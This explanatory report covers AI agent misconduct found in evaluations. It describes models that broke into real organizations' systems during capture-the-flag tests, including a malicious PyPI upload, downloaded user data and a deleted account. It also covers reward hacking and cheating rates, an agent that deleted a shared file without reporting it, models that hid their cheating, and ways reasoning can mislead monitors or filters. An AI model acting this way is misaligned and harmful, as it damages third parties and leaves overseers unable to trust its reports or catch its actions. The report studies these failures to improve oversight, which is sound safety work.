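Nobody had noticed a dangerous starting condition in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. These were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Claude models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, involving seven runs, in which models had broken into real organizations' systems.

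In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public library people use to install most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and one leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target, downloaded users' data and deleted an account.

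The test results did not reveal any of this. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company began searching its records after OpenAI disclosed a break-out by OpenAI's models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three of the incidents. The two affected organizations that it could reach had not noticed anything. The search missed a fourth incident, from January, which came to light in August when Anthropic assembled more transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

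A task score could hardly have revealed the unsafe behaviour. Anthropic has not published the scores, but it doesn't describe any of the seven runs as finding the flag. One ended when its time ran out and another when it had used up its tokens. If they all scored 0, their scores were the same as those of any run in which a model tried the exercise and failed harmlessly. Even if the malicious package had reached the intended target and returned the flag, the resulting score of 1 would have given no information about the 15 other systems.

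Anthropic then examined the causes by editing the transcripts and re-running the models from shortly before the harmful actions. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload, adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which it acknowledged that this might be so from about 11% to 88%. It continued in about 45% of reruns with or without that evidence. An explicit message that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, but in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

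The same method gave a different result for Opus 4.7. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, since the model had already recognized that. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the share of reruns in which the model interacted with the company's site from 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining interaction was read-only. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut the share to zero. The two models' scores could not have shown that they needed different corrections.

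Reruns also cast doubt on an apparent success. A third model, used only for internal research, had stopped its attack when it recognized a real company. In July, Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism about its newer models. But when researchers re-ran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The original decision may have been luck, so it was weak evidence of how the model usually behaves.

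The false statement about internet access was part of the starting condition, and such framing can matter in other settings too. In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested 21 agents in scenarios with no harmful instructions. The rate of harmful behavior depended strongly on the character assigned to the agent and on whether the instructions presented the situation as real.

### How often agents cheat

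Agents also break rules to pass the test itself. This is called reward hacking, which means satisfying the check that determines the reward without doing the task as intended. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. It warned that a model that completes a difficult task may seem to have a capability when it actually exploited a flaw in the task.

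*最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news article on the study, lists how often five models tried to cheat in cybersecurity tests. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. They include attempts that failed. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task, and probed the evaluation software for answers. The institute's staff read the transcripts before publishing results, to make sure cheating had not affected the scores.

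Asking the models did not reliably reveal whether they had cheated. The news site CyberScoop reported that they failed to acknowledge they were cheating, and that fewer than half described it as wrong when a user challenged them. More capable models didn't cheat more often, and the researchers attributed the differences between models to how developers had trained them.

Newer figures show how large those differences can be. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and describes one of the runs, in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area that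 several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A program that measured only free space would have recorded a success.

These rates don't estimate how often successful work is corrupt. Gray Swan's scenarios give agents opportunities to cheat, and such opportunities may be rarer or more common in a company's own tasks. The rates also count cheating in failed runs, while the figures from Cao and colleagues cover only successes.

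Detection can also introduce errors. NIST, the US standards agency, searched old transcripts for agents that had solved tasks with information they should not have had. People confirmed every case in its figures, but the agency warned that its search tool might have missed others. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in command-line tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one, without relying on a judge. An agent might still find a loophole that nobody planted.

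How an evaluator describes the outcome label can encourage cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing others' work. Of those that then saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

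Vaid changed only the label on a cheat, and most agents copied it even when it was labelled "rejected". The effect carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. Developers who let agents share their work therefore have to do more than mark bad examples as failures.

### What rewarding outcomes teaches

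Vaid's agents copied cheats from examples they could read. Training can have a similar effect without any examples, because rewarding outcomes reinforces whatever led to success.

Suppose an agent cheats in 5% of its runs. Cheating passes the test 95% of the time and honest work 50%. If the developer repeatedly trains the agent to imitate its successful runs, each round multiplies the odds of cheating by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. After five rounds, the agent cheats in 57% of its runs. Its success rate has risen from 52% to 75%, which looks like an improvement in skill. The same kind of training gradually stopped an agent from skipping checks on stale backups, because skipping them made success less likely.

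Anthropic's assessment includes evidence that cheating learned in training can spread to more serious behavior. The researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged reward hacking, then gave it a simulated exercise that no model could complete honestly. It could reach the flag by attacking a copy of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It did so in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models tested did. The exercise was simplified, and a model could have correctly recognized it as a simulation.

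Evidence from ordinary training is less clear. Anthropic used a language model to search its training episodes for cases in which Claude had recognized a constraint and then talked itself out of it. It found such cases in roughly 2% to 4% of episodes. Most commonly, in 42% of the cases, Claude reasoned that the tests would not check something. In one episode, Claude decided to force a program to quit, although this technically broke the instructions, because grading depended only on the final state of a file.

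These rates did not rise during training, and for Mythos 5 they fell from 3.4% early on to 2.0% near the end. Anthropic concluded that its training did not obviously reward this kind of reasoning. But the search could find a broken constraint only if the model had mentioned it, so the rate would also fall if a model learned to break constraints without mentioning it.

Anthropic can also change what counts as success. In some of its training tasks, a legitimate obstacle makes the work impossible, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts this and doesn't try to get around the obstacle. Anthropic left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and later called the omission a mistake. In a follow-up experiment, it resumed training from a midway point, where the average score for biased reasoning was about 5.2 on a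 scale from 1 (best) to 10. With more of these tasks, the average fell to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the final Mythos 5.

### Penalizing what a model writes

Penalizing a model for openly discussing its shortcuts can teach it to hide them, because it can avoid the penalty either by not taking the shortcut or by not mentioning it. Suppose a shortcut raises the expected reward by 0.4 and mentioning it lowers the reward by 0.5. An open shortcut then gets 0.1 less reward than honest work, while a silent one gets 0.4 more, so training will favor the silent shortcut.

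In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, and had a second model read its written reasoning. When they penalized reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model learned to hide the intention and often went on cheating. Counting only the openly discussed cheats would have overestimated the improvement. The researchers recommend against putting strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning.

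A written thought is both a step in the episode and evidence about the other steps. If training rewards thoughts that look harmless, they become less useful as evidence, even if nobody intended this. The risk doesn't arise in the same way when people label steps only to investigate an agent. When training penalizes a forbidden action instead, the agent can't avoid the penalty by hiding its intention, although it may still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

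### Keeping some evidence out of training

A developer therefore needs some evidence that isn't used as a training target. In mathematics, Agrawal and colleagues kept a second scorer out of training, and it exposed a model that had learned to exploit the first. For agents, the evidence could include written reasoning, command logs, the state of outside systems, or verdicts from a separate guard model.

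Written reasoning can mislead a monitor even if no one has penalized the reasoning. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, which reads transcripts after the event, on the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, leaving only the messages, commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

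By contrast, the monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's incident if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it, because the commands alone looked like an ordinary exercise. A developer could run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, and investigate if either raises an alarm. This would produce more false alarms, but a persuasive explanation could no longer stop suspicious actions from raising an alarm.

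Checking each action before an agent carries it out has similar limits. Anthropic also tested a filter that does this, and it would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. The filter's instructions allowed legitimate capture-the-flag work, which the research model's attack closely resembled.

The records have so far remained trustworthy. In METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident. However, 25 incidents involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection.

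How a developer responds to an alarm also matters. Training the agent to avoid alarms makes the monitor part of the reward, with the same risk as in OpenAI's experiment. Anthropic instead repaired or removed many of the training tasks in which its monitoring had found bad behavior. This creates less pressure to evade the monitor, because no episode earns a better score by escaping detection. Some pressure remains, since a developer who keeps changing the training until the alarms stop may end up with a model whose bad behavior the monitor misses.

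A developer can remove the incentive, as MONA does for multi-step tricks, without training against a detector, but still needs independent evidence that this worked. Planted loopholes like Efroni's could provide some if the developer uses them only for testing. If the agent were trained on them, it could learn to avoid those particular loopholes and keep using others.
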